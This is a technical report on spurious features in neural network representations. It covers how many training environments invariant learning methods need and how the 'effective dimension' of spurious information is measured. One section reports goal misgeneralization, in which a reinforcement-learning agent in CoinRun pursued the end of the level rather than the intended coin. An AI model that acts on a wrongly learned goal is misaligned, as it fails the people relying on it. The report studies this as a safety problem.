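# The effective dimension of spurious correlations in learned representations, and how many training environments it implies

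## What are spurious features, learned representations and training environments?

A spurious feature is a property of an input that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds everywhere. In photographs of birds, the bird's shape is a core feature and the scenery behind it is usually a spurious one. Classifiers tend to learn both, because ordinary training favours any pattern that lowers the error on the training data, and they then fail on inputs where the spurious pattern doesn't hold. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists several cases. Most pictures labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show flowers. Networks trained to recognize pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens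 in the X-ray scans.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines spurious features formally. It splits the input into two parts, x = (x^c, x^s). x^c is core if its distribution given the label, p(x^c | y), is the same in training and at test, and x^s is spurious if p(x^s | y) differs between the two. A background is therefore spurious only relative to a test set in which its distribution given the label changes, so a learner with a single training distribution can't tell from the data alone which part is which. It needs several training distributions that differ in the right way. This report is about how many it needs, and whether that number falls when a trained network stores the spurious features in only a few dimensions.

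### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard test case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing set of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

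A group is one combination of a label and a spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. The table gives their sizes and the accuracies of two imaginary classifiers.

| Group | Training images | Share | Classifier that uses only the background | Classifier that uses bird and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 90% |
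| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 95% |
| Average, weighted by share | | | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Worst group | | | 0% | 60% |

Published accounts disagree about which group has only 56 images. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, and Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, agree. Kirichenko and colleagues instead give the 56 to landbirds on water, as does a table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), which looks like a slip in the description. The 95% rule is consistent with both versions, since 56 is 5% of 1,113 and 184 is 5% of 3,682 whichever kind of bird each total belongs to. The difference does not affect a worst-group score, which is a minimum over the groups whatever their names,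 but it would mislead anyone who compares results group by group.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. It chooses the network parameters θ that minimize the average loss ℓ over the n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, can reveal failures that average accuracy hides. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM on Waterbirds. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group.

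The invented group accuracies in the last column of the table show how both published figures can be true at once. The lowest is 60%, and the weighted average is 0.730 × 99 + 0.038 × 90 + 0.012 × 60 + 0.220 × 95 ≈ 97.3%. Getting 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. A classifier that used only the background would still average 95.0%.

Average accuracies from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can weight the groups differently. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by each group's share of the training set. The same imaginary classifier would score 86.0% if the four groups counted equally. Wang and colleagues report an ERM average of 86.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, which is close to the 60.0% above. The different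 weights probably explain the gap in the averages, although the training details differ too.

The worst-group figure for ERM also varies between experiments. Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the training data, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. So a method that "adds 20 points" over ERM may owe part of the gain to a weak baseline. The standard ERM network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare cases. Its errors appeared only on new images, which suggests that it memorized the rare cases and never learned a rule that covers them.

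### The representation and the last layer

In a neural network classifier, all the layers except the last turn an image x into a vector h(x) of d numbers, called the representation. For ResNet-50, d is 2,048. The last layer is linear. With two classes, it amounts to one score, w·h(x) + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant, and the network predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive.

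The image affects the prediction only through h(x), but the last layer can ignore some of what h(x) contains. If moving a bird from land to water shifts its representation by a vector v, the score changes by w·v. This change is zero when w is perpendicular to v, so the background does not affect the score even though the representation still contains it. More generally, if every change of background shifts the representation within a space of r directions, a last layer perpendicular to all of them is unaffected by the background. r may be far smaller than d, in which case the network holds the spurious information in "a few directions".

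Researchers look for such directions with a linear probe. They freeze the network, fit a new linear classifier on h(x) to predict some property, such as the background, and measure its accuracy on fresh images. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can recover the property from the representation, but not that the network's own last layer uses the property or that only one direction carries it. Kirichenko and colleagues use the same technique to reduce a network's reliance on spurious features. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), fits a new last layer to predict the label on a small set in which all groups are equally common.

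None of this fixes the number of directions in advance. The background label in Waterbirds has two values but may involve more than one direction, because the backgrounds come from four kinds of scene and vary in colour, texture and light, and a network could use any of these. Studies rarely go beyond one labelled attribute. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) considers one confounder at a time, while noting that several can be active together.

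### Groups and environments

An environment is a data distribution in which the spurious features relate to the label in one particular way. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with pictures of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another 90% do. The link between cows and pasture is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which is evidence that the link is spurious. ERM on the pooled pictures discards this evidence.

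A small numerical example of theirs shows the clue at work. Let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ an effect of Y:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²; Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²; X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ is the core feature, X₂ is the spurious one, and environments differ in σ². The best linear prediction of Y from both variables has weight 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. The prediction from X₁ alone is Y = X₁ in both. Only the rule that leaves out X₂ stays the same across environments. In this example, with one spurious variable to exclude, two environments were enough to find that rule.

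Groups and environments are easy to confuse because both divide up the data. All the images in a group share a label, so a model trained on one group alone can't learn to distinguish labels. An environment normally contains every label, and usually every group, in its own proportions. The Waterbirds training set is one environment with four groups; a second could have the same birds with backgrounds that match the bird type 80% of the time. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) defines two training environments for its bird tasks this way, by how strongly label and background are correlated.

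Papers use the word "environment" differently, however. Wang and colleagues treat each background as an environment, so Waterbirds has a land environment, in which 98% of the birds are landbirds, and a water environment, in which 85% are waterbirds. They note in a footnote that these environments differ from the groups of Sagawa and colleagues. The claim that a method "needs two environments" can therefore refer to quite different data.

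The number of available training environments depends on the field. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, includes tissue images from 5 hospitals, wildlife photographs from more than 200 camera traps and product reviews by more than 5,000 people. If a method required fifty environments, the review dataset would have enough but the hospital dataset would not.

### Other datasets

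CelebA, a set of celebrity face images, is one of four more benchmarks that recur in this literature. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The ERM network trained by Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are correlated with contradiction. The pairs fall into six groups according to their label and whether they contain a negation word. The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

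CivilComments is a dataset of about 450,000 online comments (*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, 2021), and the task is to detect toxic ones. The spurious attributes are mentions of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 overlapping groups.

In Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, a classifier must predict whether a handwritten digit is below 5. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and the digit's colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. A classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy, as *Fishr* (2021) points out, so colour predicts the label better than shape in training but much worse at test.

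### A connection to learned goals

The same problem arises for systems that act. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game, with a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It could still pick up the coin on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent did so in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The position of the coin was a spurious feature, and training on more varied levels made the agent rely on it less. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) an agent trained with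 coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins placed anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, the agent kept using location as a stand-in for the goal until the region in which the goal could appear was quite large. How much variety, and what kind, prevents a system from learning the wrong goal is therefore a safety question, and Langosco and colleagues present it as one.

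### The dispute

According to Wang and colleagues, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple linear model of data with d_s spurious dimensions, invariant risk minimization and its extensions cannot generalize to new environments from fewer than d_s + 1 training environments. A common reply is that trained networks represent spurious information in only a few directions, so a few environments are enough. Some theory starts from that premise. For example, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes the feature that separates the groups as "typically simpler to represent and therefore low-dimensional". Testing this reply would require counting the directions in networks trained on data with many spurious features, then checking whether a classifier fitted on only a few environments stays accurate when features that did not vary in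 those environments change.

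## Why does the number of environments needed depend on the dimension of the spurious features?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derived the count of d_s + 1 for one training method and one model of the data. The method is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. IRM looks for a representation Φ(x) for which the same last layer w is the best possible one in every training environment. Among the pairs (Φ, w) that meet this condition, it takes the pair with the lowest average loss:

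minimize (1/E) Σ_e R_e(Φ, w), subject to: w minimizes R_e(Φ, ·) in every training environment e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. The condition should exclude features like the spurious X₂ in the earlier numerical example, since the best weight on them changes between environments. Exact optimization is difficult, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty on the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w. This gradient is zero when w is the best last layer for that environment.

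### The model of the data

Each example starts from a label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The label shifts two sets of hidden variables, or latents, and the input x is a function of both:

z_c = y·μ_c + Gaussian noise with variance σ_c² (d_c core latents)

z_s = y·μ_e + Gaussian noise with variance σ_e² (d_s spurious latents)

x = f(z_c, z_s)

The core parameters μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment, but each environment e has its own variance σ_e² and its own μ_e, a vector of d_s numbers. If the first spurious latent measures how green the background is, the first entry of μ_e measures how strongly greenness is linked to the label in environment e. An entry of zero means no link, and a negative entry means a reversed link.

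For their main result, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that f is linear and that x determines all the latents. They also assume unlimited examples from each environment, so the only difficulty is having too few environments. The ideal classifier in this model puts weights 2μ_c/σ_c² on the core latents and zero on the rest, and it is equally accurate in every environment. For complex data such as images, they expect E to be smaller than d_c, and d_c to be much smaller than d_s.

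### How a spurious direction can pass as invariant

Take any direction u in the space of spurious latents and let s = u·z_s, a single number for each input. Given the label, s has mean y(u·μ_e) and variance σ_e²‖u‖². The log-odds that y = +1 are then

log(η/(1 − η)) + [2(u·μ_e)/(σ_e²‖u‖²)]·s

The bracket is the best weight on s in environment e. If the variances are equal, this weight varies between environments only if u·μ_e does. So if u·μ_e equals c in every training environment, the same weight is best in all of them, and s meets IRM's condition even though it consists entirely of spurious latents.

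IRM will also select the classifier that uses s. Given the label, s and the core latents are independent, so adding s doesn't change the best weights on the core latents. Unless c is zero, s adds information about the label, so the classifier that uses it has a lower training loss than the ideal classifier. Better optimization or more examples per environment would not help, because the spurious classifier is the optimum of the IRM objective.

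Whether such a u exists is a matter of counting. The conditions u·μ_e = c are E linear equations in the d_s entries of u. If E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent, the equations have a solution for any c. For larger E, subtract the equation for environment 1 from the others:

u·(μ_e − μ_1) = 0 for e = 2, …, E

A direction u passes only if it is perpendicular to every difference between two means or, equivalently, if all the means lie on one flat surface perpendicular to u. Two points in a plane always share a line, and three points in space always share a plane, but one more point normally lies off that line or plane. With d_s + 1 environments in general position, the differences between one mean and the other d_s are linearly independent, so only u = 0 is perpendicular to all of them.

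### An example with two spurious latents

Let d_s = 2, with all variances equal to 1 and the two labels equally common. In the first environment, μ_1 = (1, 0), so only the first spurious latent correlates with the label. In the second, μ_2 = (0, 1), so only the second latent does. Each latent's correlation with the label changes between environments, but their sum is equally predictive in both, because u = (1, 1) gives u·μ_1 = u·μ_2 = 1. In both environments, the best weight on the sum is 1 and the sum's sign matches the label 76% of the time.

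A third environment with mean (−1, 0.5) reveals that the sum is spurious. There u·μ_3 = −0.5, the best weight is −0.5, and the sign of the sum matches the label only 36% of the time. No other nonzero direction u gives the same value c of u·μ in all three environments either. That would require u₁ = c, u₂ = c and −u₁ + 0.5u₂ = c, which together give −0.5c = c, so c and u are both zero.

The position of the third mean matters more than its distance from the others. For example, a third environment with mean (2, −1) doesn't help the learner, even though it reverses the second latent's relation to the label. Its mean lies on the line through the first two, so u·μ is again 1.

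### How exact is the threshold?

Rosenfeld and colleagues also state the threshold as E > d_s for unequal variances, under two conditions they call mild. The first is that the means are in general position. The second is that a certain ratio, built from the variances and the linear relations between the means, differs between at least two environments. With exactly d_s + 1 environments, the second condition fails, because a single linear relation connects the means and gives the same ratio for every environment. This doesn't matter when the variances are equal, since the subtraction above needs only general position, but when they are unequal, d_s + 1 environments can be too few.

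When the variance of the spurious latents changes between environments, d_s + 1 environments can be too few. Suppose the one core latent has mean 1 and variance 1 in both environments, while the one spurious latent has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The mixture z_c + 0.414z_s then has the same best weight, 2.41, in both. It predicts the label with 90% and 93% accuracy, against 84% for z_c alone, so IRM would not return the core latent by itself. The changing variance acts like one more coordinate of the environment, so the safe number is d_s + 2 environments in general position, which still grows linearly with d_s.

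According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, the earlier theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues required more than d_s + d_s/d_c environments even in its best case, and it did not cover what happens with fewer. Their own simulation had three core and six spurious latents. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the core latents alone and 99.8% using the spurious ones, as long as the spurious means kept their signs. With up to six environments, IRM performed like ERM and failed badly when the test data reversed those signs, although in some runs it found the invariant solution at six. With more than six, it came close to the ideal classifier. Optimization was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution until the researchers tuned the penalty and the learning rate.

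### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM needs so many environments because each new mean vector rules out only one more direction. Some methods that compare environments in other ways need far fewer if the data have the right structure. Wang and colleagues prove how many environments such methods need in a version of the same model, as do Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues in *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021). Zhou, Li and colleagues instead give a general condition on the environments in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026).

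| Method or condition | Environments | With d_s = 100 | Structure it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | d_s + 1 | 101 | Spurious means in general position, equal variances |
| Subspace recovery from means (Wang and colleagues) | d_s + 1 | 101 | Spurious means in general position |
| Subspace recovery from covariances (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | A spurious variance that changes in all directions at once |
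| Subspace recovery with C classes (Wang and colleagues) | d_s/C rounded up, plus 1 | 11 for ten classes | Classes whose spurious means shift in different directions |
| Iterative feature matching (Chen and colleagues) | Order of log d_s | Depends on constants | Random variation in the spurious covariances |
| Full-rank condition (Zhou and colleagues) | d_s + 1 | 101 | Shifts that span all d_s directions |

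Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), the method of Wang and colleagues, calculates the spurious directions directly. The version based on means averages the inputs of one class in each environment. Two such averages differ only because the spurious means differ, so their difference lies in the spurious subspace. E environments give E − 1 independent differences. ISR removes the directions they span and fits an ordinary classifier on what remains. In the example above, the first two environments differ by (1, −1), and removing that direction leaves (1, 1), the direction that passed IRM's condition. This version of ISR can miss the same spurious directions as IRM, so it needs as many environments, but it makes no assumption about the variances and avoids IRM's difficult optimization.

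The covariance-based version subtracts one environment's covariance matrix for a class from another's. The core part cancels, and the spurious part leaves σ_1² − σ_2² in every spurious direction, so a single comparison reveals all d_s of them, however large d_s is. This relies on the assumption that the noise variance grows or shrinks in all spurious directions together. If it changed in only some of them, the others would look like core directions.

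More classes reduce the number of environments needed, because each class contributes its own E − 1 differences and the method needs C(E − 1) ≥ d_s. Having two classes would roughly halve the number, but not in the original model. There the two class means are mirror images, +μ_e and −μ_e, so both classes yield the same differences up to sign.

Chen and colleagues give each environment its own spurious covariance matrix, which may be arbitrary apart from an added random part. In each round, their algorithm takes a fresh batch of environments and finds the largest set of directions in which the second moments of the data, given the label, match across the batch. Core directions always match, but the random part prevents most spurious directions from matching, so each round discards a constant fraction of them. About log d_s rounds remove them all with high probability, and each batch has constant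 size up to logarithmic factors. ERM and IRM can still fail on this kind of data whenever E ≤ d_s, so the randomness helps only methods that use covariances. Another algorithm needs only a constant number of environments, but Chen and colleagues call it extremely brittle.

For their condition, Zhou and colleagues sum the matrix (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ over every pair of environments. The rank of the sum is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. If the rank equals d_s, the invariant subspace is identifiable, barring exact cancellations. The rank can't exceed E − 1, so meeting the condition takes at least d_s + 1 environments. In the example, the first two environments give rank 1. Adding (−1, 0.5) as a third raises the rank to 2, while adding (2, −1) instead leaves it at 1.

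This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a remark, Zhou and colleagues say that with fewer environments identifiability "can still hold under lower-dimensional or structured spurious variation". They give no number for that case, but one can be derived from the linear model. If the variances are equal and every mean, in training or afterwards, lies on a flat surface of r dimensions, then r + 1 environments in general position on that surface are enough. This is because any direction u for which u·μ_e is the same in all of those environments also gives the same u·μ everywhere on the surface. For instance, if all means lie on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), two environments suffice although d_s is 2. The resulting classifier still uses the sum of the two spurious latents, so it is safe only as long as the mean of every environment lies on that line.

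### The linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents six small simulated problems for testing such methods. Three are basic, and the other three apply a fixed random rotation to the same data, so a method has to find directions and can't simply select coordinates. Each environment contains 10,000 examples. In the experiment that varied the number of environments from 2 to 10, every problem had five core and five spurious features. At test time the researchers shuffled the spurious features across examples, so only a classifier that ignored them could reach the lowest error.

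Example 3 is the closest to the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Each environment has a random spurious mean, and the variances are equal. With three environments, IRMv1 had a test error of 48–49%, close to guessing, while an oracle trained on data with shuffled spurious features made almost no errors. IRMv1 approached the optimum at about six environments, which is d_s + 1. ANDMask, which updates a network only along directions where most environments' gradients agree in sign, did the same. However, it failed on the rotated version.

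The other two problems did not follow this count. In Example 1, a regression task, IRMv1 came close to the oracle with only three environments and stayed close when Aubin and colleagues added more spurious features. The environments differ in a single noise variance, which changes the relation between the target and all the spurious features at once. That probably explains why adding spurious features made no difference.

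Example 2, which imitates the problem of cows and camels, shows that having enough environments may not be sufficient. Its five background features move together along one direction, so the spurious variation is one-dimensional and two environments should be plenty. Yet ERM outperformed both IRMv1 and ANDMask as the number of environments rose to ten. Aubin and colleagues point to the scale of the animal features, which are a hundredth the size of the background features. A classifier needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent has trouble learning such weights.

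Wang and colleagues repeated the classification tests with ISR over 50 random seeds. On Example 2, ISR matched the oracle with few environments, so a method designed to find the spurious variation could remove it easily. On Example 3, the mean-based version needed more than five environments, as the theorem predicts. When the researchers also let the spurious variance in Example 3 change between environments, the covariance-based version needed only two. The models' assumptions hold nearly exactly in these simulations, so the results confirm the theorems but don't show how often real data meet those assumptions.

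### When more environments do not help

IRM can fail outside the linear-Gaussian model, no matter how many environments it has. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to a label and two bits. The core bit, which represents the digit's shape, differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The spurious bit, which represents colour, differs from the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

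With an unrestricted last layer, any two such environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors. With a linear last layer, as in IRMv1, IRM selects a predictor that depends on colour more than ERM's does. In a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the IRM predictor has a squared-error loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the predictor that uses shape alone. IRM still selects the same predictor after any number of training environments are added, as long as colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each.

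The failure comes from the linear form of the condition. For a linear last layer, "best in every environment" reduces to one averaged equation per environment, and some predictors satisfy all these equations even though the expected label for a given value of Φ(x) differs between environments. More varied environments would help. According to Kamath and colleagues, IRM switches to the right predictor if the average rate of disagreement lies between 29% and 71%. With the original settings of Colored MNIST, where the shape bit is the noisier one, the linear version already selects the right predictor. The failure therefore does not always occur, but it does occur with a single spurious bit, where no argument about dimension would lead us to expect it.

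The linear count of environments gives no guarantee for a flexible nonlinear network. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that outputs only the core latents when an input lies near the training environments and all the latents elsewhere. On the training data, it differs from the ideal representation on a tiny fraction of inputs (fewer than 4 in a million for d_s = 100 and one choice of their constants), so the difference barely affects IRMv1's penalty. In an environment whose spurious mean is far from all the training means, the same predictor behaves like ERM. Their theorem shows that such a solution exists but doesn't imply that training a network would find it. A guarantee for a flexible network would require environments that roughly cover the space of possible spurious means.

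### The reply as four premises

The reply that a few environments are enough combines claims that different authors make separately. It needs four premises.

1. Trained networks encode spurious information in r directions, and r is small. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* builds its theory on this assumption. Zhou and colleagues describe the spurious signals in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds as low-dimensional, although they are describing datasets and do not count directions in a network.

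2. The number of environments needed depends on r and not on d_s. The remark by Zhou and colleagues about lower-dimensional variation comes closest to this. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote on regression that spurious latents can have an "effective dimension" below d_s, but they leave their requirement at E > d_s. If a network's representation h(x) itself followed the linear model with r spurious dimensions, the theorem would apply to h(x) and give r + 1 for equal variances.

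3. The available environments vary all r directions. Zhou and colleagues state this as a requirement, not as a fact about real data. They warn that environments can differ greatly in one coordinate and still leave other spurious directions nearly untouched. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for all d_s directions and consider it mild, since means drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely satisfy it.

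4. Deployment shifts nothing outside those r directions. Kamath and colleagues identify a broader version of this as an implicit premise of IRM: predictors that are invariant across the training environments must remain so in unseen ones. They prove that this can fail even with infinitely many training environments if the data distribution merely changes continuously with some parameter. If the dependence is analytic, meaning so smooth that its course over any small range fixes it everywhere, and inputs take finitely many values, two environments are almost always enough for IRM with an unrestricted last layer. That guarantee excludes a property that stays constant over a whole range of environments and begins to vary only in deployment, because an analytic function that is constant over a range is constant everywhere.

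## What does "effective dimension" measure, and which values follow from the method alone?

The premise that a network encodes spurious information in a small number of directions, r, means little without a method for counting them. Researchers count them in at least six ways, and the same network can score 1 on one measure and 100 on another. Some methods can give only small values, whatever the network has learned.

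| Measure | What it counts | What limits or alters the value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the mean differences between environments | Independent directions in which a class's average representation differs between environments | At most E − 1 per class |
| Rank of the covariance with an attribute | Independent directions in which the average representation differs between the attribute's values | At most C − 1 for C values |
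| Rounds of iterative nullspace projection | Linear classifiers to remove before a new one fails | Scaling of the data, sample size, stopping rule |
| Principal components for a set share of variance | Directions of largest variance that together reach, say, 90% | The chosen share |
| Participation ratio | How evenly the variance spreads over directions | Between 1 and the rank |
| Neurons or sparse-autoencoder features | Single coordinates, or entries in a learned dictionary of directions, that respond to the attribute | The number of neurons or the size of the dictionary |

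The design of the environments can fix the value of the first measure. Suppose moving a waterbird from land to water shifts its average representation by a vector v. Two environments differ only in the share of waterbirds they show on water, which is 95% in one and 80% in the other. The waterbird averages in the two environments then differ by 0.15v. A third environment with a share of 60% adds another multiple of v, so the rank stays at one however many such environments there are.

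### Measures based on variance

Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. The participation ratio summarizes their variances λ_i in one number:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that shrinking one of the n variances gives a value between n − 1 and n, so the ratio is a soft lower bound on the rank. This bound can be very loose. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a subspace with ten formal dimensions and an effective dimension close to two. Another measure, the effective rank, uses the entropy of the variances. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that the effective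 rank is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small variances.

A made-up example shows how much these numbers can differ. If one direction has variance 100 and a hundred others have variance 1 each, the rank is 101, the effective rank is 20 and the participation ratio is 4. The first principal component covers half of the variance, but covering 90% takes 81 components.

The theorems about environments concern exact rank, so a small participation ratio doesn't satisfy them. A linear classifier can make up for a direction's small variance with a large weight, although gradient descent may be slow to reach that weight, as in the cows-and-camels problem of Aubin and colleagues. Sample size also limits the measured dimension, because a covariance matrix estimated from n images has at most n − 1 nonzero variances. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land can therefore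 show at most 55 dimensions.

### Why erasing a binary attribute takes one direction

Let Z be a binary attribute, such as a water background (1) or a land background (0), and let p be the share of inputs with Z = 1. The covariance between the representation h and Z is

Cov(h, Z) = E[hZ] − E[h]E[Z] = p(1 − p)(E[h | Z = 1] − E[h | Z = 0])

This is a single vector of d numbers, so its rank is one, or zero if the two means coincide. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this vector is all that linear erasure has to remove. According to their theorem, no linear classifier can predict Z better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the covariance is zero. (A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives more than the average of their losses.)

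The first half of the proof assumes that the covariance is zero, so both values of Z have the same mean representation. For each value of Z, a linear classifier's average output over the inputs equals its output at their mean. Jensen's inequality then implies that replacing each input with the mean for its value of Z can't raise a convex loss. Since the two means are equal, the classifier now gives the same output for every input, so no linear classifier can beat the best constant guess.

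If the covariance is not zero, some linear classifier beats the constant guess that Z = 1 with probability p. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the gradient with respect to the weights at the constant guess is E[(p − Z)h] = −Cov(h, Z), so a small step along the covariance vector lowers the loss.

For an attribute with C values, each value j contributes one vector, P(Z = j)(E[h | Z = j] − E[h]). These C vectors sum to zero, so at most C − 1 of them are independent. A linear map erases the attribute exactly when it sends all of them to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the map that does this with the smallest average squared change to the representation. It rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, projects out the span of the rescaled vectors, and reverses the rescaling.

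A measured dimension of one for one binary attribute is therefore not a finding about the network. The value is the same whether the network has a single background detector or thousands of background cues spread over all its neurons. How the attribute is coded determines the maximum. If a researcher relabels the backgrounds in Waterbirds by their four kinds of scene, the same network can yield up to three directions. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports a similar effect for representations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When free-text self-descriptions replaced the categorical labels, the singular values of the covariance matrix fell off much more gradually, which indicates a higher effective rank.

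### What the single direction contains

The covariance direction for a spurious attribute usually includes some of the core feature as well. In the Waterbirds training set, 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. Let u be the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird on the same background, and let v be the shift that water causes for either bird. The difference between the average image on water and the average image on land is then

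v + (0.852 − 0.016)u ≈ v + 0.84u

If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, projecting out this mixture leaves 64% of the background shift and shortens the difference between the birds to 77% of its original length. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that uses a cow's horns to predict a grassy background. Its method estimates a spurious and a main-task subspace together, keeps the two perpendicular, and uses statistical tests to decide how many directions each contains. The number of directions it finds depends on those tests and on the assumption that the subspaces are perpendicular.

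*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if label and attribute are correlated, linear erasure cannot remove the attribute both overall and within each label unless the representation also loses its linear information about the label. Suppose an erased representation has the same mean for both backgrounds, both overall and within each kind of bird. The overall background difference is then 0.84 times the remaining difference between the birds, and since the first is zero, the second must be too. In the paper's tests of LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, an attribute remained detectable within labels in every model.

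Erasing an attribute within each label takes more directions. Each label contributes its own mean difference, so two labels and a binary attribute can require two directions, and K labels and a C-valued attribute can require up to K(C − 1). The same background can therefore count as one direction or two, depending on whether the researcher holds the label fixed.

### One direction or a hundred neurons

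Suppose a representation has 100 independent neurons, each with variance 1, and water backgrounds raise the mean of every neuron by 0.2. A classifier that reads one neuron and puts its threshold halfway between the two means identifies the background correctly 54% of the time. If it reads the sum of all 100 neurons instead, the means are 20 apart and the standard deviation is 10, so it is correct 84% of the time. It needs to sum 46 neurons to reach 75%.

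| Measure applied to this network | Value |
|---|---|
| Rank of the covariance with the background | 1 |
| Rounds of iterative nullspace projection, with unlimited data | 1 |
| Principal components for 90% of the variance | 90 |
| Participation ratio of the whole representation | 99 |
| Neurons that respond to the background | 100 |

"One direction" and "a hundred neurons" both describe this network correctly. Deleting neurons one by one brings the accuracy down to 50% only when all 100 are gone. Subtracting the average activation from every neuron brings it down to 50% in one step, because this projects out the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

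Now suppose we add a second environment of black-and-white photographs, and that half of the neurons respond to colour and half to texture. Water still raises each of the 50 texture neurons by 0.2 but no longer affects the colour neurons. The background shift is (0.2, …, 0.2) in the first environment and (0.2, …, 0.2, 0, …, 0) in the second. Neither is a multiple of the other, so together they have rank two, even though the network hasn't changed.

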